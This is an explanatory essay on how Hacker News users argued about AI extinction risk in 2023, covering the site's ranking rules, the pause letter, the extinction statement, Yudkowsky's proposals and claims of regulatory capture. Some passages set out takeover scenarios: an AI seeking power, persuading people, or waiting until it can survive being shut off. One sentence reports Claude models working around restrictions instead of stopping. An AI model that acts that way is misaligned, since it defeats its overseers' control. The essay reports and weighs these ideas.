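# How Hacker News argued about AI risk in 2023

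## Hacker News and the events behind its 2023 arguments about AI risk

Hacker News is a website where programmers and startup founders share links and argue about them. Y Combinator, a firm that invests in startups, owns and funds it. In 2023 its users argued at length over whether artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, who gained from saying it could, and what companies and governments ought to do. The big threads mostly followed events elsewhere, such as the release of a new model or an open letter. How the site works also affected which of those threads people saw.

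### How the site works

Paul Graham, one of Y Combinator's founders, launched the site in February 2007 as Startup News and renamed it Hacker News that August. He stopped running it in 2014. By 2023 its public moderator was Daniel Gackle, who posts as "dang".

Hacker News users submit stories, which are usually links but sometimes questions headed "Ask HN". Each upvote from another user adds a point. Comments appear below the story, with each reply under the comment it answers. According to Hacker News' *FAQ*, the basic ranking divides a story's points by a power of the time since its submission, so a story falls unless it keeps getting new votes. After two weeks, its thread closes to new comments.

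Hacker News users can downvote comments but not stories, and only once they have 501 karma, which is roughly the upvotes a person has received minus the downvotes. The site shows downvoted comments in fainter text. In 2014 its managers briefly had the software remove comments with enough downvotes. Users objected that this punished unpopular opinions too harshly, and the managers reversed the change, as Sam Altman reported in *An Update on Hacker News* (2014). Altman was then president of Y Combinator and later became chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

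Flags have a stronger effect than downvotes. A flag is a user's report that a post or comment breaks the rules or does not belong on the site, and anyone with about 30 karma can file one. Flags push a story down the page, dang once explained, and enough of them kill it, which means the software closes the thread and hides it from everyone except users who have opted to see dead posts.

Heated threads also fall in the rankings without anybody flagging them. *How ranking works* (2013), an outside analysis of the site's code and behaviour, described a penalty for stories with more comments than votes. In the published code, once such a story passes 20 comments, the software multiplies its score by (votes ÷ comments)². On the live site, the penalty seemed to start at 40 comments and use an exponent closer to 3. A story with 300 votes and 400 comments would keep 56% of its score with an exponent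 of 2 and 42% with an exponent of 3. Those numbers may have changed by 2023, but the FAQ still lists software that demotes "overheated discussions". A story about AI risk that drew more comments than votes could therefore drop off the front page with no moderator involved.

Altman's history with Y Combinator, which owns Hacker News, raises a question about bias. According to the site's FAQ, the team is editorially independent and moderates less when Y Combinator or one of its startups is the topic. In November 2023, a story headed "Before OpenAI, Sam Altman was fired from Y Combinator by his mentor" reached at least 641 points and 568 comments. That is consistent with the FAQ, but one story can't settle whether moderation is biased.

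### Terms and camps

A large language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next in text by training on enormous amounts of it, which enables it to write prose, answer questions and produce code. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims people intend. Extinction risk, in these arguments, is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of every human.

Four camps recur in the threads. Doomers think advanced AI may well cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control. People often use the word as an insult, but it is also the shortest label available. Skeptics doubt that language models understand, reason or lead to dangerous AI. Present-harms advocates hold that bias, fraud, job loss, surveillance and concentrated power deserve attention before extinction does. Accelerationists want AI developed faster and with few restrictions, and some of them belong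 to an online movement called effective accelerationism, or "e/acc".

Many users fit none of these camps, or more than one. In the November thread on Altman's firing, one commenter sided with caution against e/acc and said it was their first time on the "(small-c) conservative side of a split". Another expected neither catastrophe nor utopia.

### The events of 2023

On 14 March, OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind the first ChatGPT. The announcement drew 4,091 points and 2,507 comments on Hacker News, according to Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, a tally of popular links to OpenAI's own pages. Seventeen such links passed 500 points in 2023, and most announced products or features. People on the site were using these systems and building businesses on them while they argued about where the technology might lead.

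Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale dangers from technology, published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March but became public on about the 29th, the day the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio co-signed it, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key actor, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks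 on synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

The letter raises both present harms, with machines flooding information channels with propaganda and automating away fulfilling jobs, and the risk of humanity losing control of its civilization, so nearly every camp could find something to support or attack. Its first footnote cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* beside the 2021 paper that gave skeptics the phrase "stochastic parrot", meaning a language model that strings words together by probability without grasping their meaning. Some readers took the letter for a call to stop all AI research. The institute answered within days, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that the pause applied only to training models beyond GPT-4 and that systems already on the market could stay there. More than 1,000 researchers and technology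 leaders signed in March, and the count on the institute's page later reached 31,810.

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He had founded LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI risk at the centre of the "rationalist" community. In TIME on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none, but that the letter understated the danger and its proposal did not go far enough. He wanted large training runs stopped worldwide, with no end date.

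On 1 May The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, had left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. Hinton was much harder to dismiss as an outsider than Yudkowsky. On 16 May Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models, a proposal that would have put his own company and its smaller rivals under the same regulator.

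The extinction statement followed on 30 May. This single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and names pandemics and nuclear war as comparable risks. It doesn't propose a pause, a law or a regulator, so people who disagreed about those could sign it. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people signed at first. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading labs, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) noted that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio,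 had not signed either.

The press release did mention harms that AI was already causing and called it crucial to address them, but this did not satisfy the present-harms camp. On the same day, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that history suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

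People inside the industry pushed back at the end of October, days before a British government summit on AI safety. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, accused large technology companies of stoking fear of extinction to win regulation that would burden their competitors. LeCun made a similar charge and said the outcome to fear was a few companies permanently controlling AI. The thread on his remarks had 575 points and 591 comments in early November. These are minimum figures, because such counts keep rising. An early snapshot of the thread on Altman's firing shows 1,341 points, less than a quarter of its eventual total.

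That firing, on 17 November, produced the largest AI thread of the year, with 5,710 points and 2,530 comments. OpenAI's board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023) called this wording scathing by corporate standards. The traffic strained Hacker News's server, and a moderator asked people to read in a private browser window, where pages loaded faster. Within a week Altman had agreed to return, and by the end of the month eleven more stories about the affair had each passed 500 points.

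AI risk was one of several reasons Hacker News users gave for their interest in OpenAI's firing of Sam Altman. A user named soneca asked about that interest in *Why is OpenAI firing Sam Altman such a big deal?*, after noticing that the announcement had become the site's third most upvoted story ever. The answer that soneca accepted listed six reasons, two of which concerned existential risk and a split inside OpenAI over how to handle it. Other commenters said they depended on OpenAI's software and feared losing access, knew Altman from Y Combinator, or simply enjoyed the drama. One commenter adjusted for the growth in voting since 2011, when the site's record story, on the death of Steve Jobs, drew 4,338 votes. The average front-page story drew about 63 votes in that week and about 146 in the week of the firing, so the Jobs story's total was equivalent to about 10,000 votes in 2023, compared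 with the 5,341 that the Altman story had by then. Users flagged soneca's question, too, despite its 129 points, and another commenter could not see why.

The affair also brought effective altruism into the argument. The movement tries to do the most good with given resources and funds much work on AI risk. *OpenAI Facts from a Weekend*, a compilation on LessWrong, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives had discussed ridding the company of its associations with the movement shortly before the firing.

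### How much of the site was about AI

Zach Perkel, who works on applied AI at the software firm Fractal, counted AI stories among 24,910 posts that reached the site's top ten between January 2019 and mid-August 2025. He found 89 in the last quarter of 2022 and 174 in the first quarter of 2023, according to Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025). The sample averages about ten posts a day, so AI's share of the top stories rose from roughly a tenth to nearly a fifth.

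The cause of the jump is less clear. Gizmodo connects it with ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November 2022. FAUN.dev's *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?*, a short summary of the study, credits GPT-4 instead. Quarterly totals are too coarse to separate the two explanations, because ChatGPT was available for only the last month of the earlier quarter and GPT-4 for only the last two and a half weeks of the later one.

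Perkel had a language model, GPT-5-mini, classify the posts, and it rated 52% of the AI material positive. That figure pools several years and covers AI of every kind, including product launches, so it doesn't show that a small majority disagreed with the doomers. The labels also don't separate doomers from skeptics, since a doomer's warning and a skeptic's complaint that chatbots are useless would both count as negative, while a post that marvelled at GPT-4 would count as positive even if its author feared what came next. When Perkel submitted the study to Hacker News as *When did AI take over Hacker News?* (2025), some commenters disputed the labelling of one essay, which he had described as "pretty negative". They thought it only asked whether people wanted the future on offer.

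A keyword count can find AI stories without a model's judgement. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues, 2025) used about fifteen keywords, including "llm", "chatgpt" and "openai", to find AI stories among those that linked to software projects on GitHub. Between May 2022 and May 2024, 2,195 of 24,650 stories matched, or 9%. Reactions were mostly neutral, and more were positive than negative, but they were reactions to software that someone was promoting. The paper describes its count as a minimum, because a title can concern AI without using any of the keywords. For example, one of the main stories about Altman's firing had the headline "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", which contains no AI terms.

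All of these figures measure attention to AI in general. They also come from a self-selected group, the people who chose to open an account and then to vote or write on a given day. The site tells them to upvote what they find intellectually interesting, whether or not they agree with it, so a reader who thought LeCun was wrong might well have upvoted the story to start an argument. Readers who disapproved could not downvote the story and could only flag it or join the 591 comments.

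## Whether AI could cause extinction: doomers and skeptics

Doomers on Hacker News were arguing about machines that nobody had built yet. In the November thread on Altman's firing, a commenter explained that doomers normally feared a later system that could outthink people, not language models, or at least not any then in development. The commenter's reason was that people, as the smartest species, had taken over almost the whole biosphere, and that other species now live or die at human whim.

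Much of the case concerns goals, because a more capable machine would be less of a threat if its goals reliably matched people's. The same commenter said that nobody knows how to build an intelligence whose goals will hold up outside the conditions of its training, and used evolution to illustrate the problem. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and for most of history human desires served that end well enough. Then people invented contraception, and birth rates in almost every developed country fell below replacement. If AI training works similarly, good behaviour in tests doesn't show how a system will behave elsewhere.

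Odd goals alone don't explain why an AI would kill people. In a May thread on Altman's licensing proposal, one commenter offered an explanation by quoting Hinton, who had said that getting more energy is a subgoal that almost always helps in biology, and that robots might decide the same about electricity. The point came up again in a November 2025 Hacker News thread shown on frontpage, an alternative reader for the site. One commenter thought developers would have to deliberately train an AI to lie and amass power. Another replied that a shepherd doesn't need an inborn desire to kill wolves, only a desire to keep the sheep. That is a good reason to think power and deception are useful for many goals. Whether a particular machine would resort to them depends on how far ahead it plans and how well training can discourage them, and neither commenter had evidence on that.

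Doomers doubted that people would notice the trouble and stop, because of competition. A commenter in the May thread described a "multi-polar trap", in which each company or country gains by running stronger AI even though all of them lose if everybody does. The AI would not need its own factories at first, since it could earn money and pay people to do whatever it could not. The commenter imagined an AI that starts out doing things for humans and gradually comes to act on its own, with no moment when it is obvious that someone has to stop it.

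For AI to cause extinction, somebody must build a machine capable of it, its goals must be bad enough to matter, and people must fail to stop it. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, ends up with a 12.5% chance of extinction, while someone who gives each step 90% ends up with 73%. So two people can find every step plausible and still disagree about whether the danger justifies drastic action.

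### Yudkowsky's article and the airstrikes

Yudkowsky was close to certain, and he asked for drastic action. In TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he argued that the danger begins when AI becomes smarter than people, and that nobody can calculate in advance where the important thresholds are. The field had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He wrote that researchers could not learn from their failures, as engineers usually do, because the first failure would kill everyone.

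He therefore wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips companies use to train these models, and to cap the computing power anyone could use for training. The cap would fall as algorithms became more efficient, and militaries would get no exemption.

According to a comment on a 2025 repost, which also reached the front page, the main 2023 Hacker News thread on the article had 219 points and 404 comments. Ratios like this trigger the site's penalty for heated threads. If the published formula, which squares the ratio of points to comments, still applied, the story would have kept about 29% of its ranking score.

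Most of the outside attention went to the passage on enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not joined the agreement, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* described him as asking people to fear a hypothetical catastrophe more than the nuclear war his measures might cause.

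Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first, or using them on data centers, and would have said so plainly if he had. He thought the allies had to say explicitly what they would do, because a nuclear-armed rival that expected them to back down might go ahead.

Vice's headline is less unfair than he made it sound. He ranked preventing AI extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange, which is reasonable for someone who thinks everyone will otherwise die. Accepting a risk of war is still different from wanting one, and a strike by governments under a treaty is different from private violence. But bombing a country that never signed the treaty is an act of war, even if it is described as deterrence. The case for the proposal depends on his confidence that the data center would otherwise kill everyone.

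Some people who shared Yudkowsky's fear of AI rejected his remedy. Hinton told Wired that he did not think Yudkowsky was crazy, but that talk of bombing data centers was "not helpful". He had also told The New York Times that, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody could know whether a company or country was developing AI in secret. Yudkowsky's plan to track every GPU sold depends on Hinton being wrong about this, at least for very large training runs.

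On LessWrong, a commenter raised a different objection, that a long ban helps only if making AI safe is hard but possible and governments can cooperate long enough to work out how. The commenter doubted that both conditions would hold. If safe AI is easy, a ban wastes decades, and if it is impossible, a ban only delays extinction. Another commenter replied that nobody knew how hard the problem was, so it was better to be cautious. The objection is weaker than it looks, because a ban that only delayed extinction by thirty years would still give people thirty more years of life.

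### "It only predicts the next word"

Many skeptics thought the discussion ignored what a language model does. Given the text "47 + 38 =", the model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It might give 90% to "85", 4% to "75" and spread the rest over other tokens. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

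During training, the computer compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the model to reduce a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is 0.11 if the model gave "85" a probability of 0.9, and 3.2 if it gave 0.04. This procedure doesn't check whether the text is true or its arithmetic is correct.

A commenter in the November thread pointed out that ChatGPT's job is to produce the most likely continuation of a text, so it can do that job correctly and still get the facts wrong. Others were unimpressed by its exam results, since computers had been able to pass school algebra tests since the 1970s without being as clever as a three-year-old. In the May thread, a skeptic observed that nobody had a theory of why abilities emerge from training a model to predict text, and called it "outrageous" to extrapolate from a few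 surprising results to doom.

"Stochastic parrot" became the short name for this view. The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), whose authors included the linguist Emily Bender, the PhD student Angelina McMillan-Major, and Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team. According to *AI Does Not Exist*, a video script, Google fired Gebru a few months before the paper came out. The paper criticised the race to build ever larger language models for its social and environmental harms and its cost. It presented these models as dangerous, so anyone who uses the phrase to argue that they are harmless is reversing the paper's argument.

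Skeptics argued that a model only learns to predict text, so it cannot reason, and therefore cannot be dangerous. The first step assumes that a system trained to predict text can never learn to reason in the process.

A commenter in the May thread disputed that premise. The commenter wrote that these systems learn algorithms that let them go well beyond their training data, and that anyone who says they "simply" predict the next token is being "severely shortsighted". The commenter also cited proofs from category theory, but these concern what a network can learn in principle and don't show what ChatGPT had learned.

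A model could memorise the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. But there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any collection of text could contain, so a model that reliably predicts their sums must have learned a way of adding.

ChatGPT was not reliable in 2023. One commenter said it knew the rule for adding numbers of any size but often failed to apply it. Another replied that a person with two seconds and no paper would do no better, and that ChatGPT could get the right answer if asked to work step by step. This looks like patchy reasoning, which makes ChatGPT hard to rely on but also counts against the claim that it cannot reason at all.

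The comparison with autocomplete has the same weakness. When amichail asked Hacker News *Who got the insight that autocomplete can yield intelligent chatbots?*, the accepted answer was that autocomplete and chatbots share a basic concept but commonly use totally different algorithms. The concept also covers a crude command in the text editor Vim that finds words beginning with the letters already typed, so calling a program autocomplete reveals very little about what it can do. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that developers train a model on prediction without knowing how the finished model works inside or which abilities such training can produce.

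Yudkowsky went further in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, arguing that predicting text can demand more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists a hash, which is a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a password and very hard to reverse, followed by the password. The person who wrote the page only had to choose a password and run a program, but a model that predicts the page from left to right has to crack the code. Human ability is therefore not a natural ceiling on what the training rewards. This doesn't mean any model gets that far, since rewarding a prediction doesn't make it possible.

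The inference from "cannot reason" to "cannot be dangerous" is even weaker. A commenter in May assumed, for argument's sake, that a future GPT-7 could only recombine its training data. If asked to solve humanity's problems, the commenter argued, it might still combine what it had read about overpopulation, hacking and the genetic control of mosquitoes, and cause a laboratory to release a contagious agent that makes people infertile. A skeptic objected that this scenario requires the model to have a will and a plan, which skeptics deny it has. The objection is fair, but it doesn't remove the simpler danger that a person who wants to cause harm could get the biochemistry from the model.

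Some people seemed to argue both that AI was too stupid and that it was too powerful. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked supporters of the pause letter whether they had been ridiculing GPT as a stochastic parrot until about a week earlier. He added that if GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, then GPT-5 ought to be safer. A person could consistently hold both views by worrying about unreliable software in important jobs now and about capable software later. But the two worries call for different remedies, and a pause on more powerful models addresses the second.

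### The comparison with nuclear war

In the November thread on Altman's firing, commenters argued about whether doomers need to explain how doom would happen. One blamed the split between doomers and everyone else on "dogma". A further comment said that neither the fears nor the hopes had been substantiated, which left only taste and opinion. Somebody then asked whether that put AI doom in the same category as nuclear war, as something many experts think could happen, that would be very bad, and that "hasn't happened yet".

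One commenter replied that fears of nuclear and biological annihilation had ample empirical grounds, while fears of the singularity, the idea of runaway machine intelligence, had none. Another argued that both sides in a nuclear war would have working bombs and missiles, that politics could go wrong as it had in 1914, and that the Second World War had shown that firepower could level cities and kill tens of millions. Experts could calculate the outcome. For AI, the commenter said, there was "no mechanistic model" and no expert had a specific extinction scenario.

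The person who drew the comparison had a valid but small point. The fact that a catastrophe has never happened is poor evidence that it can't, especially if nobody would survive to record it. But this is true of every imaginable catastrophe, so it doesn't help anyone decide which ones to worry about. The skeptics were right to judge that by asking about parts and mechanisms.

The skeptics overstated how strong the case for extinction by nuclear war was, however. The proven parts of that case support tens of millions of deaths, which would be horrific but far short of extinction. The rest depends on claims about climate and famine that no war has tested. Nor could anyone compute when politics would go "sideways". Anyone who waits for proven technology may also recognize a danger too late. Leo Szilárd worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, twelve years before anyone had a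 bomb. But he did have a mechanism, so the skeptics' demand for one is still reasonable.

A doomer replied that a mechanism was unnecessary. If Magnus Carlsen starts a game of chess a pawn down against you, you can't say how he will win, but you know he probably will. We can predict this because chess players have records. In the Elo rating system, a player's expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where *d* is the lead in rating points. Carlsen's rating was roughly 2,850 in 2023, so he could expect 0.999 points per game against an amateur rated 1,650, and starting a pawn down would not change the result. No such ratings exist for machines against humanity. The comparison also assumes, without argument, that the machine's handicap would be small. People would start with the power stations, the chip factories and the army, which may be a much larger advantage than a pawn.

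The doomer also offered a rough mechanism, in which a superintelligent machine would act mainly by talking people into doing things that mostly seemed harmless or sensible. This answers the objection that software can't act physically, but it is much less detailed than the nuclear account because it leaves out what the harmless-looking steps would add up to.

The skeptic's last argument was that defenders would have AI too. If somebody used it to make a plague, others would use it to design and print a vaccine. This might work against a human attacker if the vaccine could spread as fast as the disease. It wouldn't help much if the defenders' own AI systems had the wrong goals.

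### Science fiction, off switches and small probabilities

Commenters often dismissed AI risk as science fiction. In May, one accused people worried about alignment of "hyping up science fiction stories" and so enabling regulatory capture. Another replied that things that appear in fiction can still happen, although the fictional version will be unrealistic because writers need drama. Both can be right. Films may well have made a robot uprising feel more likely than it is, but that is a reason to check the argument rather than dismiss it.

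"Just unplug it" is a better objection because it is about a specific defence. A commenter in the May thread thought AI was no existential threat so long as people remembered the off switches and kept a human in charge of them. Others told this person to try turning off the internet. Companies and governments would depend on the system, copies would be running in many places, and some of the people running them might be malicious. A good skeptical reply in the November 2025 thread was that an AI that wrecked the world's computers would also wreck the machines it runs on. But a patient AI would presumably foresee this and wait until it could keep those machines running.

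Doomers and skeptics disagree over whether anyone would recognise the danger in time and be willing and able to shut down every copy of the AI. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude models had worked around restrictions instead of stopping, which counts against assuming that an AI will respect the limits its operators set.

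Doomers could also argue that AI risk deserved attention even if catastrophe was unlikely. In August 2025 the Hacker News user godelski called the chance of doom "quite low" but still took safety seriously, because the harm would be so great that the probability only has to be more than approximately zero. Critics compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence makes belief the best bet because the reward is infinite.

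The comparison fits some versions of the argument and not others. On LessWrong in 2023, a commenter who put the risk at about 1% called Yudkowsky's proposals "deranged" at those odds. Someone answered that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million. Insuring against a one-in-a-hundred disaster isn't mystical if some evidence supports the 1%. But if any probability above zero is enough, the argument works equally well for every disaster anyone can imagine.

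The same reasoning can also count against restricting AI. A LessWrong commenter estimated that ageing would kill between 1.9 and 3.8 billion people over thirty years, and argued that anyone who thinks only advanced AI can cure ageing should count those deaths against a thirty-year ban. If we take the lower figure and count only people alive today, the ban would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 24 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. This assumes AI would cure ageing immediately. The required cut is smaller if the cure is slow or doubtful, and far smaller if future generations count.

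### Experts and failed predictions

When skeptics called these fears absurd, doomers could point to Hinton. One May commenter listed him with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook; Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented an influential kind of neural network; and Hassabis. The commenter said that all four expected something like a singularity fairly soon and were concerned about ruin, though not all of them thought it the most likely outcome.

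Hinton's opinion is most valuable on the speed of progress. He told The New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. He had spent his life on neural networks and changed his mind after watching what they could do, which should trouble anyone who thinks only gullible outsiders are impressed. But whether such machines would take control also depends on institutions and human behaviour, and he had no special authority on those. LeCun, another expert who had won the same prize for related work, rejected the extinction argument. A skeptic in the May thread called Hinton's view "pure speculation", which was too dismissive of his knowledge but fair about the missing theory.

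Others looked at the forecasters' record. A commenter in November complained that "singularity folks" had been continuously wrong, and that a decade earlier they had blamed robots for unemployment and said the job market would never recover. Older users remembered earlier waves of excitement about AI. Failed predictions are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they are less useful against a claim that gives no date. A forecaster's record also can't include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be alive to check it.

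A LessWrong commenter complained that Yudkowsky's theory predicted a great deal about superintelligence but nothing about the AI systems people were actually building. If that is right, people can't test the theory on existing systems and have to take its predictions about superintelligence on trust.

Skeptics made forecasts too. In the same November thread, one commenter suggested that language models "might already be hitting a wall", another called them a dead end, and a third said the field was still working on the problems of the early 1960s, just with faster computers and more data. These claims now look wrong. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. Both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). The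 problem had been open since the late 1970s, so no model could have copied a proof from its training text.

The proofs also count against the premise that a system built on text prediction can never reason. A narrower premise, that prediction alone is not enough, could still be true, because developers now also train their models by rewarding correct answers. The proofs make the first step of the extinction argument, machines that outthink people, much harder to dismiss. But a proof of VP ≠ VNP is not evidence of what the system that wrote it would do if it controlled a power station.

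## Who gains from the warnings: present harms, open models and acceleration

Hacker News commenters repeatedly responded to warnings about AI by asking what the people giving them stood to gain. They could ask this without taking a view on whether language models reason. The heads of the leading AI companies were among those giving the warnings, and one had asked the government to license his own industry.

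### How a licence could protect the company that asks for it

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to favour themselves over competitors. In the version that commenters applied to AI, the leading labs warn of catastrophe, which persuades politicians that ordinary law is not enough. The labs then call for licensing, and they help write the tests. Licensing brings audits, lawyers and delay, and much of the expense is the same for a small company as for a large one. Compliance that costs $2 million a year takes 0.2% of revenue at a lab that earns $1 billion and 40% at a startup that earns $5 million.

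A licence that held developers responsible for later misuse could also put an end to free, open models while leaving paid ones on sale. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download the model, alter it and run it. A lab that sells access through its own servers can cut off a customer who misuses the model, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

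Altman's Senate testimony in May fitted this account well. According to Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’*, he proposed licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", and an agency that could grant and revoke licences. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* accused him of seeking a moat, business slang for lasting protection from competitors. It quoted a leaked Google memo on open-source developers: "they are lapping us". If free models were catching up, a licensing requirement would help the leading companies most.

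Altman told the senators that he did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects, but added, "We still need them to comply with things" (Fortune, 2023). A high threshold for regulation would have exempted most of them at first. A commenter in the May thread thought this made regulatory capture easier, because small companies that grew to the threshold would have to raise huge sums for compliance or sell themselves to a company already above it. That could happen, but training a model at the level of GPT-4 was already extremely expensive, so compliance would have had to be very expensive too to keep out a newcomer that could afford the training.

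The thread was plainly about the testimony. One commenter drafted a letter for readers to send to their senators, objecting to what Altman was telling the Judiciary Committee "today". The commenter, an engineer at a company that makes products with AI, argued that the company could never have invested in the technology if such rules had existed two years earlier. The engineer wanted Congress to leave research alone and check systems when they were ready for widespread use. Another commenter offered a shorter letter that accused Altman of rent-seeking and promised to watch the senator's campaign finances for bribes.

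Other commenters pushed back, and one asked whether the engineer was arguing with what Altman had said or with what the engineer imagined he would say. Another suggested a one-page public registration with a contact and a description of the model and its training data, which would hardly ruin a startup. A third wondered whether OpenAI expected and wanted the backlash because it would lead to no oversight at all. Commenters had by then attributed the same request both to a wish for regulation and to a wish to avoid it, so no one could tell from the request alone what Altman wanted.

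Commenters made the argument again two weeks later, in the Hacker News thread on the extinction statement. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum reported that the most common objection in the thread was that the labs were attempting regulatory capture, and that the top two comments at the time both made it. The reader also saw plenty of disagreement with that objection and thought some of the discussion was surprisingly good. This is one person's impression of the thread at an early stage, posted on a forum where many people would have welcomed the statement. The statement did not propose licensing, so anyone who saw it as regulatory capture had to connect it with proposals made elsewhere, such as Altman's.

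### Ng and LeCun

In May, commenters could only guess at the motives behind the warnings, but by November they could cite Ng and LeCun. Ng told The Australian Financial Review that the companies stoking fear of extinction would rather not compete with open source. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) also quoted him calling licensing proposals "massively, colossally dumb", but he said he favoured "thoughtful regulation".

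LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", Tangermann reported in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. LeCun wanted AI platforms to be open source because, he argued, they would come to hold all human knowledge and culture, and everyone should be able to contribute to them.

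Ng and LeCun were useful to people making the capture argument because doomers could not dismiss either as ignorant of the technology. Ng had taught Altman at Stanford, and LeCun had shared the Turing Award with Hinton. But their technical expertise gave them no special insight into why a rival was lobbying, and both inferred the motive largely from the incentive, as the anonymous commenters had.

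They also had incentives. LeCun's employer, Meta, had released its Llama 2 model openly that summer and stood to lose from rules against open models. Ng invested in AI startups. In his November letter to readers, *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), he disclosed that a company in his fund's portfolio had helped make a course he was advertising.

Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) took Hassabis to be another of Ng's targets. Hassabis denied that he was trying to capture regulation. Hinton replied that his departure from Google did not fit the theory of a big-tech conspiracy. Elon Musk replied that the risk came from supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". If he is right, a rule could cover those clusters and exempt small startups.

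Ng had been less certain in June. In *Existential Risk?*, another letter to readers, he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction, but that he respected Hinton and Bengio and felt obliged to keep an open mind. In the November letter he reported that the subject tended to make senior American officials roll their eyes, though he thought European officials took it more seriously. If he was right about the Americans, fear of extinction was a poor way to persuade Washington to pass a licensing law.

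### What a motive can show

The most direct reply to the capture argument, made in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, was that most signatories of the extinction statement were academics. A professor with no AI company has no market position to protect. One commenter answered that professors could gain too, because signing a statement about a distant catastrophe requires no sacrifice and diverts attention from present problems that they contribute to and could help solve. They might also gain grants and fame. That may be true of some of them, but it is not regulatory capture, because none of these rewards depends on a rule that keeps out competitors.

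Most heads of the largest technology companies, with Musk the main exception, were playing down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving quickly. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, told The New Yorker that AI was no different from how microwaves work. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought AI was more likely to save people than destroy them. These statements count heavily against Ng's version, which blamed large technology companies, and less against LeCun's, which was about the heads of three labs.

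Altman's record also counts against the simplest form of the theory. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no model to protect then, so he didn't invent the belief for his Senate testimony, though he may have found it more convenient later.

Even a proven motive would not settle whether a warning is true. A self-interested warning is weak evidence of danger, but that doesn't make it evidence of safety. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, and is sure that Altman would warn about it either way. His warning should leave the estimate at 10%, because it was equally likely whether or not the danger is serious. Now suppose that Hinton was three times as likely to leave Google and speak out if the danger was serious.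 His warning should triple the odds, from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises the estimate to 25%. These numbers are invented, but the point doesn't depend on them.

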